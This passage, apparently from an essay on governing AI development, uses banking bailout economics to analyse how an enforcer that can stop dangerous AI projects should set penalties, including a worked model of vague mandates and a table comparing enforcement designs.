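If depositors and bankers expect the government to do the same thing, they can agree and the project goes ahead. But if depositors expect a closure and bankers expect a rescue, depositors want at least 112.5 and bankers can promise no more than 106. The project doesn't happen, even though it is worthwhile and both sides know everything about it except what the government would do. Vinogradov suggests linking rescues to economic events that everyone can observe, so that expectations match.

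A laboratory and its investors could disagree in the same way about how an enforcer would treat a project it had stopped. The enforcer could be vague only about the penalty, not about whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the penalty is really 50, but half of all laboratories expect no penalty and half expect 100. In the worked model, with a private loss of 100, laboratories that expect no penalty have catastrophes 1% of the time, and those that expect 100 have them 0.1% of the time. The average is 0.55%, three times the rate when everyone knows the true penalty. Laboratories that expect 100 also become too cautious if the enforcer stops 2% of safe projects by mistake, because they give up safe projects worth up to 2, instead of up to 1 if they knew the true penalty.

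A vague mandate could work better if laboratories were cautious and treated an unknown penalty as a large one. But people racing to build powerful AI seem unlikely to be the most cautious, and vagueness may also be hard to maintain. In September 2007 Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, warned in a public letter that large emergency loans would penalise banks that had "sat out the dance". Very soon afterwards, the Bank lent to Northern Rock, so banks that had taken the letter as a forecast would have been wrong. An enforcer's first few interventions would likewise reveal much of what its mandate had left unspecified.

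### The designs compared

In the table, E marks entries based at least partly on evidence from banks or other analogues, and T marks entries based on theory alone. Even the E entries are inferences, since nobody has tested any of these designs on an enforcer.

| Design | Care | Over-restraint | Remaining catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with no penalty | Lower, sometimes only slightly (E) | Little (T) | Usually lower than without an enforcer, but can be unchanged or higher (T) |
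| Stop with a fixed penalty | Higher for actors with little to lose, if they can pay; lower for those with more to lose than the penalty (T) | Grows with the penalty and with mistakes (T) | Low (T) |
| Smaller penalty for laboratories that report dangers | Lower than with the full penalty (T) | Less than with the full penalty (T) | Low if reports make the enforcer much more reliable (T) |
| Charges that rise with danger | Higher, with some evasion (E) | Some, if the enforcer overestimates danger (T) | Low if the charges track the real danger (T) |
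| Early action in stages | Higher among the weakest actors (E) | More frequent mistakes, but milder ones (T) | Depends on early warning signs, which banking rules often missed (E) |
| Penalty only for those at fault | Higher (T) | Little if the enforcer assigns blame accurately (T) | Very low (T) |
| Vague penalty | Lower among optimists, higher among pessimists (T) | High among pessimists (T) | Higher than with a known penalty of the same average size (T) |
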